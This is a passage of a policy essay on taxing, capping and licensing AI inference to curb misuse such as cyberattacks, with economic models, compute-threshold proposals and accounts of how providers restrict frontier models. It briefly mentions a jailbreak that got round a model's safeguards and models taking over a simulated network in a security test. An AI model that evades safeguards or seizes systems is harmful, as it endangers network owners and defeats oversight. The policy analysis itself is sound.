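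A lower fee might still lead attackers to use fewer tokens. On the success curve used earlier, the next million tokens adds about 0.078/B to the chance of success, where B is the number of millions already used. An attacker who cares only about money and gains G dollars from a success will keep going until 0.078G/B falls to the price of another million tokens, including the fee. In the table, G is $20,000. The last column assumes that ordinary users pay $1 per million tokens before the fee and have a demand elasticity of 0.5.

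| Fee per million tokens | Budget the attacker chooses | Chance of success | Fall in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 | 50 million tokens | 30% | 82% |
| $310 | 5 million | 12% | 94% |
| More than about $540 | None, because no attempt pays | 0% | 96% |

The last column applies the elasticity at prices far above any at which economists have measured it, so its figures are only rough. They do show that a fee would eliminate most ordinary use before it had much effect on this attacker.

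The fee needed to make attacks unprofitable rises in proportion to the attacker's gain. Deterring someone who expects $2 million instead of $20,000 would take a fee of about $54,000 per million tokens. A 50-cent fee changes the decision only for attackers who gain between about $7 and $26 from each success. Anyone who gains less would not have tried even without the fee, and anyone who gains more will still try. Real attackers also spend time and risk prison, so the true range is higher, but still narrow because the fee adds only a few dollars to the cost of each attempt.

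The government would not want a fee of $540 anyway if it cared about all users. When the fee rises slightly, users give up tokens whose value to them, minus the provider's price, just equals the fee. Society loses that net value but avoids the harm those tokens would have done. The best uniform fee therefore equals the average harm done by the tokens that a small increase would eliminate.

Suppose attackers use one in every 10,000 tokens, each million of their tokens does $1,600 of harm, and everyone else's tokens are harmless. If a fee makes attackers cut back in the same proportion as other users, the best fee is 16 cents per million tokens. If attackers cut back only a tenth as much, the best fee is about 1.6 cents. The less attackers respond to the fee, the lower it should be, because a larger share of the use it prevents is harmless.

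### Who keeps buying when the price rises?

A uniform fee leaves tokens with the people who will pay the most for them. Suppose a student would pay $30 for a long run to check an app for security flaws, a small hospital would pay $300 to test its network, and a criminal group expects to make $6,000 from the same run. A price of $35 would exclude the student, and a price of $1,000 would exclude the hospital as well. Only a price above $6,000 would deter the criminal group, and that price would also exclude the student and the hospital.

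Economists usually count this selection as a strength of markets. In 1977, Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, asked when markets serve the people with the greatest need. He considered goods such as medical care, where society may want to meet needs regardless of income. In his model, a person's demand is

x = a − kmp + n.

Here p is the price, and a and k are constants. The person's need is n, which averages zero. An extra dollar matters to the person by an amount m, which averages one and is higher for the poor. The ideal is for everyone to get the average amount available plus n. Equal rations miss this by n. A market price misses it by kp(m − 1), because the rich buy too much and the poor too little. Weitzman measures each system's loss by the average square of its misses, so the advantage of the price over equal rations is

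V(n) − k²p²V(m),

where V is the variance. The price does better when needs differ widely, and rationing does better when incomes do.

For example, let a be 12 and k be 1, in millions of tokens a day, and suppose there are 8 million available per person. The market price is then $4. Half of the users are rich, with m at 0.5, and half are poor, with m at 1.5. At every income, needs are 1 million above or below average. A rich user with little need buys 9 million tokens, and a poor user with great need buys 7 million. Ideally, the rich user would get 7 million and the poor user 9 million. The formula gives 1 − 4 = −3, so equal rations of 8 million do better than the price. If needs were 3 million above or below average, it would give 9 − 4 = +5, and the price would do better. A higher price also favours rationing, because income then has more effect on what people buy. This is a further objection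 to the very high fees that deterrence would require.

Weitzman measures need by how much people buy compared with others of the same income, so an extortionist who wants many tokens counts as needing them. His paper doesn't consider harmful users, and including them weakens the case for a price. A successful criminal group has both a strong demand for tokens and plenty of money, so it would be among the last users a high price excluded. Equal rations don't identify criminals either, but they prevent anyone from buying a very large amount.

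A fee deters the users who value tokens least, which helps society if harmful users value them less than others do. That may be true of pranksters, people testing a model out of curiosity, and senders of the least profitable spam, but it is unlikely to be true of ransomware groups or state intelligence services.

### Fees on developers

Companies that build advanced models are few and easy to identify, so a fee on them avoids some of these problems. Whether it makes them more careful depends on what they believe about the danger and on how they compete.

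Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer who can sell a new AI system to everyone at once or test it on a limited number of users first. Harm to the public grows with the number of users, and the developer bears only a small part of it. If the government bills the developer afterwards for the actual damage, and they agree about the risks, the developer makes the choices that are best for society.

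This arrangement fails when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. Suppose a release would earn $100 million, and the regulator estimates a 10% chance that it causes $2 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the system should stay off the market. A developer who puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only $20 million and releases it.

Charging the expected damage in advance is more effective, because the developer has to pay regardless of what it believes. In the model, such a tax leads to the right final decision, because it is zero for a system that is worth releasing and takes all the revenue from one that is not. But it works badly at the testing stage. Optimistic developers think that tests do little harm and that a profitable release will follow, so at any given tax rate they test on more people than pessimistic ones do. The regulator could correct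 for this by setting a different tax for each developer, but it can't observe their beliefs, and optimistic developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on the number of test users, followed by approval or withdrawal, gives the best result without that information.

The model uses the public's beliefs about the risk, which the regulator shares, to evaluate every outcome, so the case for limits is weaker if the regulator is the one who is mistaken. That case also applies more to introducing a new AI model than to using an existing one day to day. A per-token fee reduces use whatever the customer believes about the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could match the limits if it confiscated the revenue of any developer who departed from the approved number, but such a tax is effectively a quota.

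Competition creates a different problem. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. A higher price for compute makes developers buy less for both purposes, so it could increase or reduce safety.

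The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

s = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ),

and performance is B × (performance compute)^β. A and B are constants, and θ, which has nothing to do with the forecasting error in Weitzman's formula, measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds by 2^(α − θβ). With identical developers, a higher price therefore improves safety only if

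θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1, and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 1.5, halving both kinds of compute raises that chance to about 91.5%. If θ is 0.5, the same cut lowers it to about 88%. A fee on research inference could therefore make laboratories less safe if the safety work they give up would have helped more than the slower progress does. A lower fee on safety work would avoid this, but laboratories could use the same chips for either purpose and would have a reason to label other work as safety work.

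Jensen and colleagues also consider a government that charges developers different prices for compute. Making compute cheap enough for one developer brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small discount can raise that chance, even if it goes to the developer that worries most about disaster, because its rivals then cut corners to keep up.

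These results come from solving the model by computer for many combinations of numbers, so they are patterns and not theorems. The model assumes that no developers join or leave the race, and that winning is worth the same however capable the winner's system is. The safety of a dominant developer depends on that second assumption, since a company that profits from every improvement would have a reason to keep racing even without rivals. Most importantly, nobody knows the value of θ. As evidence that safety may keep up with performance, the paper cites a 2022 Anthropic study of chatbots, in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as models grew. The relationship may differ for systems that can do research themselves.

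### What a fee does well

Fees suit harm that many people cause in small amounts. Suppose a spammer writes messages of 1,000 tokens each and earns 30 cents per thousand messages after all other costs. A fee of 50 cents per million tokens adds 50 cents per thousand messages, which makes that business unprofitable. A spammer who earns $10 per thousand messages will carry on, but will at least pay for some of the damage. The government doesn't have to find either spammer or decide which messages are spam.

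The fee also applies to every token, so users save money on each token they don't use, whereas someone well below a quota has no reason to use less. Cuban hopes this will lead companies to reuse earlier results and send simple requests to smaller models. Luckey replies that they already have enough reason to economise. The extra incentive is still useful for reducing energy use, but it is less useful for preventing misuse, because an attack that takes half as many tokens is no less harmful.

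Where a fee fails to deter dangerous use, the revenue it raises may be a better argument for it. If each token does the same expected harm, a fee equal to that harm raises enough to compensate all the victims. The government could instead spend the money on repairing software or catching attackers. Faivre and Cen recommend using AI taxes to fund oversight, since many existing rules depend on monitoring and auditing that governments struggle to pay for. The House bill would fund none of these, because all its receipts go into the fund for jobs and related training.

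Taxes also have practical advantages. Faivre and Cen point out that companies already know how to file them and governments already audit them. In the United States, Congress can also pass a tax through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most other laws need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. To collect a flat fee from providers, the tax office would only have to know how many tokens each company sold, so the fee need not lead the government to track all AI use, as Luckey warned a token tax would. Deciding who may use a model, and for what, requires much more information about individuals.

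Faivre and Cen nevertheless see taxes as an addition to other rules, and they doubt that taxes suit violations of rights such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Taxes also suit serious attacks poorly, because society wants to prevent them even when the attacker is willing to pay. A fee that rose steeply with the size of a run would spare people who ask short questions. But security testers need long runs too, so someone would still have to distinguish them from attackers.

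## How would caps, permits and licensed access work?

A quantity limit can apply to a country's computing power, to each AI system or to a single customer. The broadest limits require the least information about individual users, but proposals for them mostly target future superintelligence and would barely affect today's attackers.

### Limits on computing power

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, wants governments to limit how much computation goes into an AI system's output and how fast the system runs. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes starting limits of 10^27 FLOP for any output and 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would also have to report on models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second, a speed that takes about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He hopes to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human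 ability, because he thinks nobody could control it.

The limit on an output also counts the computation used to train the model. Under the accounting rules in the essay's appendixes, a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP could use at most 10^26 more on one answer. If another model wrote its training data, that model's computation counts too. Earlier computation in an agent's run also counts if it could have affected the answer, back to the last point at which a person significantly changed the input. These rules would close both gaps Ord found in training thresholds, which were extra inference after release and inference inside the laboratory. The sample implementation in the same appendixes is simpler and applies the 10^27 limit to training alone, so only the speed limit would restrain inference.

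A speed limit sets a minimum time for a task. At 10^20 FLOP per second, a task that needs 10^26 FLOP takes at least 11.6 days, during which people might notice that something is wrong. But the limit is far too high to affect the attacks that researchers have measured. A model with half a trillion parameters uses about 10^12 FLOP per token, so a system at the limit could produce 50 million tokens, enough for a long hacking run, every half second. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that answering 2.5 billion prompts a day, as OpenAI does, takes roughly 10^27 FLOP a year. That is about a third of what Aguirre's limit would allow a single system in a year.

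Both limits are quotas per system, so total inference could keep growing as companies added systems. They would also be awkward to apply to a data centre with many unrelated customers. The appendixes approximate a system's speed by the speed of the cluster it runs on, so a million separate conversations would count as one very fast system.

Aguirre expects the limits to need revision. He cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, a result that takes 10^27 FLOP now would take about 10^25 in five years. An international agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved, or raise it once developers could guarantee safety. He also concedes that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

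In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes licensing data centres above a lower speed, 10^17 FLOP per second, which about 100 H100s would reach. These data centres could keep operating if they tracked their hardware and checked who their customers were. Developers would need separate licences to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP or to build an application on a licensed model. Applications would get automatic approval unless they significantly upgraded the model's capabilities. ControlAI doesn't say whether a much larger inference budget would count as an upgrade.

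ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* traces the plan to *A Narrow Path*, a proposal to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre also endorses that proposal, but he thinks it needs even more political will than his own proposal does because it would put all frontier development under one international body. A reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that monitoring large data centres does little to stop improvements in algorithms.

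The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, would restrict training much more tightly but set no limit on inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Anyone keeping more than 16 H100 chips together (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

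Scher and colleagues would not restrict inference because they want training to stop before anyone has built a dangerous model. They concede that governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures, if a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe when run or automate much of AI research. A year after they wrote this, OpenAI's models took over the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, an undefended simulation. That doesn't prove that such a model exists, but it makes it harder to assume that controlling training is enough. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could also support a serious attack. With a half-trillion-parameter model, they could generate 50 million tokens in roughly one to seven hours, depending on how fast each chip actually runs.

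None of these plans limits a country's total inference. A US rule from the last days of the Biden administration came closer, because it rationed AI chip exports by country, and a country's stock of chips limits how much inference it can do at home. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rule's supporters greatly understated the cost to countries in the middle tier. Malaysia, for example, had been on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

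### Permits that companies can trade

Any cap on total inference needs a way to decide who gets how much. Bornstein and Bedi would have a regulator give large AI companies free yearly allowances for the power they use to run models for customers. Training would be exempt, because they think a limit on it would damage research. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years. Each company would receive

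A = O × B × C

allowances. O is the amount of computation the company does, B is a benchmark for how much power a unit of computation should take, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can set for each company.

Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computation. One uses 0.8 units of power per unit of computation and the other uses 1.2. If the benchmark is 90% of the average, or 0.9, and C is 1, each company gets 90 allowances. The efficient company needs 80 and sells 10. The other needs 120, so after buying those 10 it is still 20 short and must become more efficient or run its models less.

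Free allowances still discourage use, because a company that uses one gives up the chance to sell it. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company that does x units of computation suffers a loss of x^(−k) from imperfect performance and pays a for each unit. It does best with

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If the allowance for one unit sells for b, the best amount falls to

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and an allowance price equal to the cost of computing, use falls by 29%.

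The model treats each company's allocation as fixed, but under the allocation formula, a company that does more computation gets more allowances. Bornstein and Bedi mention the two-year rolling average that the European Union uses in its carbon market. With that average, one extra unit of computation this year would raise O by half a unit in each of the next two years, so a company exactly at the benchmark would eventually get back every allowance it used. If both companies in the example doubled their computation, their combined allocation would rise from 180 to 360.

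The scheme would therefore reward efficiency without doing much to limit total inference. This suits its purpose of cutting emissions and helping smaller companies compete. A regulator concerned about dangerous capability would have to set a fixed limit on total inference and measure it in computation instead of power, because a power cap would allow more inference each time chips became more efficient.

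Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes fixing the total amount of computation, but for large training runs rather than inference. A regulator would auction permits for that total, and independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, with lower multipliers for better safeguards. A run of 10 units would need 5 permits at a multiplier of 0.5 and 20 at a multiplier of 2. If permits cost $1 million each, a developer that improved its safeguards enough to move from 2 to 0.5 would save $15 million on that run. The auction revenue could pay for auditors and safety testing in countries that lack them.

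Because of the multipliers, the scheme caps estimated risk rather than computation. A hundred permits would cover 200 units of computation if every developer had a multiplier of 0.5, but only 50 units if every developer had a multiplier of 2. The cap is therefore only as reliable as the evaluations. To apply the scheme to inference, the evaluators would have to consider the customer and the purpose as well as the developer, because a hospital and a criminal can use the same model.

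### Are a hospital's tokens a substitute for a stranger's?

Permit trading works best when it doesn't matter who uses a permit, so it suits Bornstein and Bedi's environmental aim better than it suits preventing misuse. If a hospital summarises fewer patient records and sells its spare permits to an unknown buyer who uses them to attack computer networks, total inference stays the same but the harm rises.

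Under Christoph's multipliers, the unknown buyer would need more permits for each token. This may not fully solve the problem, because Williams shows that fixed quotas can do better than tradable ones even when the trading ratio matches the ratio of expected marginal harms. One reason is that the ratio may be right for the planned amounts but wrong after trading.

Suppose the regulator plans for the hospital to use 100 units and the buyer 10. Each hospital unit does $1 of harm, perhaps through errors or leaked data. The buyer's marginal harm at 10 units is $10, so the buyer needs ten permits per unit and the hospital needs one. If the buyer's demand jumps by five units, the hospital gives up 50 units to supply the permits. This avoids $50 of harm at the hospital, but the buyer's five extra units do $75, because the buyer's marginal harm rises by $2 with each unit above 10.

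Fixed quotas would have prevented that trade, but they would also have prevented a security firm with valuable new work from buying the tokens. A separate fee for each kind of use might be better in that case. For most misuse, the harm from a stranger's tokens doesn't depend on how many the hospital uses, and Williams found that tradable permits are never the best choice under that condition. The hospital's tokens and the stranger's are closer to substitutes when the harm comes from total volume, as it does with electricity use and, to some extent, spam.

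Williams also suggests that regulators should let firms save permits when harm depends on an accumulated stock, but not when it depends on the current flow. Published attack methods accumulate, but whether attacks overload hospitals depends on how many are under way at once. A company that had saved a year's permits could use them all in one week, as could anyone who took over its account.

A regulator could create separate markets, one for hospitals and another for security firms, so that only similar users traded with each other. Most of the protection would then come from the licences that determine who may enter each market.

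### Limits on capability, identity and tokens

Anthropic already sells one model in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and reserved Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Anthropic says both versions use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also passes on requests that might help someone copy its abilities into another model. Approved biology researchers can also use Mythos 5, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

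This division doesn't depend on how many tokens a customer buys. Forrester lists the same price for both versions, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the same five levels of reasoning effort for both. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic cut the charge by 75% for text the model had already processed, which made long runs cheaper, but kept Mythos 5.1, the unrestricted version, available only to vetted partners.

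The table separates the kinds of limit that providers use.

| Limit on | What the provider decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which requests the model will fully answer | Fable 5 passes some security questions to a weaker model | Blocks some harmless work, and attackers can disguise their purpose |
| Identity | Who may use the less restricted version | Selected partners get Mythos 5 | An approved user may be dishonest or lose control of an account |
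| Tokens | How much an account may use | A subscription has a usage limit | Affects heavy users whatever they are doing |

OpenAI also gives fuller access to security researchers whose accounts it has verified. Kassianik and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that verification can matter far more than the size of the budget.

Limits on capability affect many innocent users because attacks are rare. Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. Suppose they trigger in 4% of a million daily sessions, and 1,000 of the million are attacks. Even if the safeguards catch every attack, 39,000 of the 40,000 affected sessions belong to people with no bad intent. Most of these people just get a somewhat worse answer, because a weaker model responds instead. But security staff and scientists are affected repeatedly,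 because their work involves the kinds of questions that trigger the safeguards.

Ordinary rate limits restrict tokens, but providers use them mainly to share scarce chips among customers. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* describes customers hitting their limits within 45 minutes. Customers can often pay to continue. Forrester reports that several Claude subscriptions included Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, after which subscribers needed usage credits. Limits that customers can pay to exceed give little protection against an attacker with money.

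A token quota would be more useful when added to an identity check. Suppose a criminal takes over an approved security firm's account, and each attempt to break into a network uses 50 million tokens and has a 30% chance of success. With a quota of 10 billion tokens a month, the criminal could make 200 attempts and expect 60 successes. With a quota of 500 million tokens, enough for the firm's planned work, the criminal could make ten attempts and expect three successes. The firm would have to request more tokens before a large job, but the provider could then check what the job was.

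### Government control of releases in the United States

The American government has also begun to influence who may use the most capable models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and then to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was covered. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

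Ten days later, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from using Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls the ban chaotic. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models altogether and restored them on 1 July. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Transformer calls the decision an arbitrary form of licensing, because the government had no agreed threshold and acted only after customers had started using the model.

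The legal basis was also weak. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that export law is a poor fit, because the answers a foreigner might get from a model do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone is not a release. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not lawfully require licenses unless an existing law or a new one from Congress allowed it.

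In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Reddy notes that within weeks of the order, the government had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

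These powers are an extreme form of quantity control. They can cut a model's use to zero, for everyone or for a group, but they do not limit how many tokens an approved customer may use. Nationality is also a poor guide to how dangerous a user is. The June ban, for example, covered a German hospital's security team but not an American ransomware gang.

Even so, the executive order may have created a test that a better licensing system would need. NYU Stern argues that the test could show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, giving officials a firmer basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order did. The case for a quantity limit is strongest when a regulator knows where such a threshold lies. But developers can plan for the threshold only if the government tells them what it is and what happens to a model that crosses it.

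### Writing inference into existing rules

Regulators could also extend to inference the rules that now cover training. In 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who do very large amounts of computation, but it left inference for later. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposes three additions to the EU's code of practice. Model providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can choose for one call to the model, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and log the model's reasoning in high-risk uses.

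None of these is a limit, but a regulator could turn the declaration and the tests into one. A provider could then offer only the budgets at which it had tested the model, and would have to test again before offering more. The budget would have to cover the whole task, because an agent makes many calls. Five hundred calls of 100,000 tokens each use 50 million tokens, even if no single call looks unusual. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents can multiply inference, but the proposed declaration covers each call separately.

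Ruiloba Portilla's estimates could help a regulator set the limit. If about 25 times more inference makes up for ten times less training, the regulator could keep a model trained with 10^24 FLOP below the usual performance of a 10^25 FLOP model by limiting its inference to less than 25 times the normal amount. The regulator would need to review the limit regularly, because newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores level off. The estimates also come mostly from science and mathematics benchmarks, so the right limit for hacking could be quite different.

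Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that these additions would not cover every route to a dangerous model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a recommended budget but cannot control how long other people run it. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can also acquire some of the larger model's abilities without a large inference budget.

### What the limits would cost

A regulator has to set a cap for a fast-growing market. Use on the OpenRouter marketplace tripled in 27 weeks. At that rate, a cap set 50% above current use would bind after ten weeks, and even one at ten times current use would bind after about 13 months.

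Regulators can also set a cap too high. Christoph recalls that the EU issued too many carbon permits at first and the price crashed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%. He concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none. But the EU had years to correct its mistake, and a cap on inference could become outdated in months. A permit market would at least give the regulator some warning. A price near zero means the cap has almost no effect, while a rapidly rising price means it is keeping out valuable work. The price doesn't measure harm, though, so the regulator can't use it to judge whether keeping out that work is justified.

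Scher and colleagues respond to the same problem by preferring a low limit. They accept that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they argue that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends computation as the measure because governments can define and enforce a threshold before anyone has built the dangerous system. The downside of a low limit depends on how much useful AI it prevents. In 2025, their limit was already below the training compute of the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

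When a limit binds, someone has to decide who goes without, which gives officials room for favouritism. Even Bornstein and Bedi's market leaves room for it, because the regulator can raise C to reward clean energy or lower it to punish past violations and "monopolistic actions". In their two-company example, raising C from 1 to 1.33 would give the inefficient company all 120 allowances it needed. That company might find it cheaper to lobby for the change than to improve its data centres. Transformer raises a similar worry about the June ban, since the government was already in conflict with Anthropic and outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive. A licensing law could reduce that suspicion with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal in which the government has to justify a refusal.

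Limits can also protect established companies. If a regulator hands out permits according to past use, a new company gets none. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme gives allowances only to companies above a certain amount of computation, so the smallest would have none to sell, although Bornstein and Bedi expect small, efficient companies to earn money by selling surplus allowances. An auction would let newcomers bid on equal terms, though richer companies could outbid them. Licensed access creates a different advantage, because a partner with Mythos can search its products for flaws with a model that its competitors can't fully use.

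Defenders who are not yet on an approved list have to wait. If models' time horizon on hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated, a security team that waits two months for approval works with a model whose time horizon is about a quarter shorter than the newest model's. Customers may also have to accept more monitoring. Forrester reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, which could be a problem for a hospital or law firm with confidential records.

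Licensed access can also put defenders ahead. Anthropic gives its Mythos model to security teams and infrastructure providers and restricts access for everyone else, so these defenders can find and repair flaws before most attackers have an equally capable model. A uniform fee or cap can't do this because it treats attackers and defenders alike. The advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model elsewhere, perhaps one with open weights, and it helps only the defenders the provider has chosen.

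Many organisations may have more urgent needs than access to the best model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that focusing on frontier models can distract from basic authentication, resistance to phishing and checks on the software that organisations buy. A hospital could fix weak login security while it waited for a licence.

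## Can either instrument be enforced?

A government can enforce a fee or cap on inference only if someone can measure it and users can't easily get it elsewhere. Neither condition holds well today, although some instruments need less measurement than others.

### What to count

A rule could count tokens, operations, chip-hours or dollars. Suppose a customer generates 50 million tokens with a small model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, then another 50 million with a large model that uses 500 billion. Both jobs run on H100 chips at a third of their top speed, and each chip rents for $2 an hour.

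| Unit | Who can count it | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The company running the model | 50 million | 50 million |
| Operations (FLOP) | The company running the model, by calculation | 5 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Chip-hours | The cloud company or whoever owns the chips | 4.2 | 42 |
| Dollars | The buyer and the seller | $8 | $83 |

The two jobs are equal when measured in tokens. A rule based on tokens also has to specify which ones count. An agent rereads the record of its work before each new action, and providers charge much less for text the model has already processed. If a run uses 100 million tokens and only 2 million are newly written, a fee of 50 cents per million adds $50 if it covers every token and $1 if it covers only the new ones.

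A count of operations reflects the size of the model, but it depends on conventions. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. An H100 can also do about twice as many operations per second if it stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, so the rules would have to say whether an 8-bit operation counts in full. An outsider who knows only the chip-hours has to guess how busy the chips were. At full speed, the 42 chip-hours in the table would have produced 1.5 × 10^20 operations, three times the true figure.

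Chip-hours are easier to check because chips are physical objects and cloud companies already bill for their time. The regulator would need a conversion rate for each type of chip, since a newer chip does more in an hour. Measuring compute in dollars needs no technical standard, but the dollar amount falls whenever prices do, and a flat monthly subscription has no price for a single run. Only the company running the model can therefore count the units that best indicate what a run could do.

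### Who can read the meter

The model provider knows which account made each request, which model answered and how many tokens it used. But it has a reason to overstate the count to customers if it bills by the token, and to understate it to the government if it owes a token tax. A tax office could compare invoices with tax returns, but subscriptions and free services don't produce an invoice for each token. Irwin and colleagues add that a provider could hide the tokens a model uses for reasoning, split the same text into fewer tokens, or secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one.

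They propose that cloud companies collect the tax data instead, since these companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. The audit would have up to three stages:

1. The cloud company checks the provider's reported token count against its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the provider pays a "norm" rate based on average use for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway.
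3. If that fails too, the provider has to show outside auditors how it generated the tokens.

Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to do the first two stages reliably. For now, enforcement would depend on the third stage, which providers are likely to resist because it exposes trade secrets. The checks would also be less independent when one company owns both the model and the data centre, because Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on the combined company, leaving it to check itself.

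The norm rate might raise money reliably, but it would be a poor deterrent. Suppose the norm is 1 million tokens per task, and a provider reports a run of 50 million tokens as an average one. At a fee of 50 cents per million tokens, the provider would pay 50 cents instead of $25. The shortfall would be largest for the longest runs, which matter most for cyberattacks.

Measurement could also happen on the chip. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can run a program and produce evidence that nobody altered it. Irwin and colleagues suggest using this to confirm token counts during generation. Researchers still have to show that it can work at scale, without slowing inference much or revealing customers' data.

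Even without cheating, a meter may undercount tokens. In the example from the first section, a $4 fee or a cap of 6 trillion tokens a day gives the best level of use. If the meter misses a fifth of all tokens, the effective fee falls to $3.20 and use rises to 6.8 trillion. Under the cap, users can generate 7.5 trillion before the meter shows 6 trillion. The cap does worse in this case, but the fee would do worse if users responded nearly twice as strongly to price.

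A provider deciding whether to hide tokens weighs what it would save against the penalty it risks. If auditors catch 5% of hidden tokens and the penalty is $100 per million, the expected penalty is $5 per million, which is enough to deter evasion of a $4 fee. Under a cap, though, the permit price can rise to $7 when demand is unexpectedly high, and hiding tokens then saves more than the expected penalty. The regulator would need a penalty of at least $140 per million to deter evasion at that price.

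*The Optimal Pricing of Pollution When Enforcement is Costly* argues that the best emissions tax usually comes with enough enforcement to make every firm comply. The main exception is when the regulator can base inspections on something observable that tends to rise with a firm's actual emissions. For inference, the regulator could use electricity consumption, and inspect a data centre more often if it used far more power than its reported tokens could explain. The same analysis usually favours different tax rates for different firms, partly because some cost more to monitor, whereas most token tax proposals set a single rate.

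### When a yes-or-no check is enough

Weitzman's point that a limit may need only a pass-or-fail check applies to only some quantity controls. Under a cap with tradable permits, a company must hand over a permit for every unit of compute it uses, so the regulator has to count those units, as it would to charge a fee.

Licences and hardware limits can be enforced with less information. An inspector who finds 100 H100s in a building knows that they can't exceed about 10^17 operations per second, however busy they are. The estimate of operations from chip-hours was three times too high, but a hardware limit requires only an upper bound. Similarly, a provider can set its software to stop any run at 50 million tokens without reporting the length of shorter runs to anyone.

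Compliance is harder to check when a licence depends on what the customer is doing. An inspector can confirm that a security firm has a licence and stayed within its quota, but can't always tell how the firm used the compute, because the same commands can test a client's network or attack someone else's. Per-account limits are also weaker when one buyer can hold several accounts.

Weitzman also raises the practical question of who sets the rule. If an executive agency sets prices and the legislature sets quantities, prices are easier to adjust but more exposed to lobbying. In the United States, these roles are roughly reversed for AI. A token tax needs an act of Congress, while the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Quantity limits can therefore keep up with new models more easily than a tax can, but they also give companies more opportunity to lobby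 for exceptions.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

All of these measurements assume that there is a provider to inspect. A user who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one, so the value of a fee or cap depends partly on how good those models are. The AI Security Institute compared them with closed models in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

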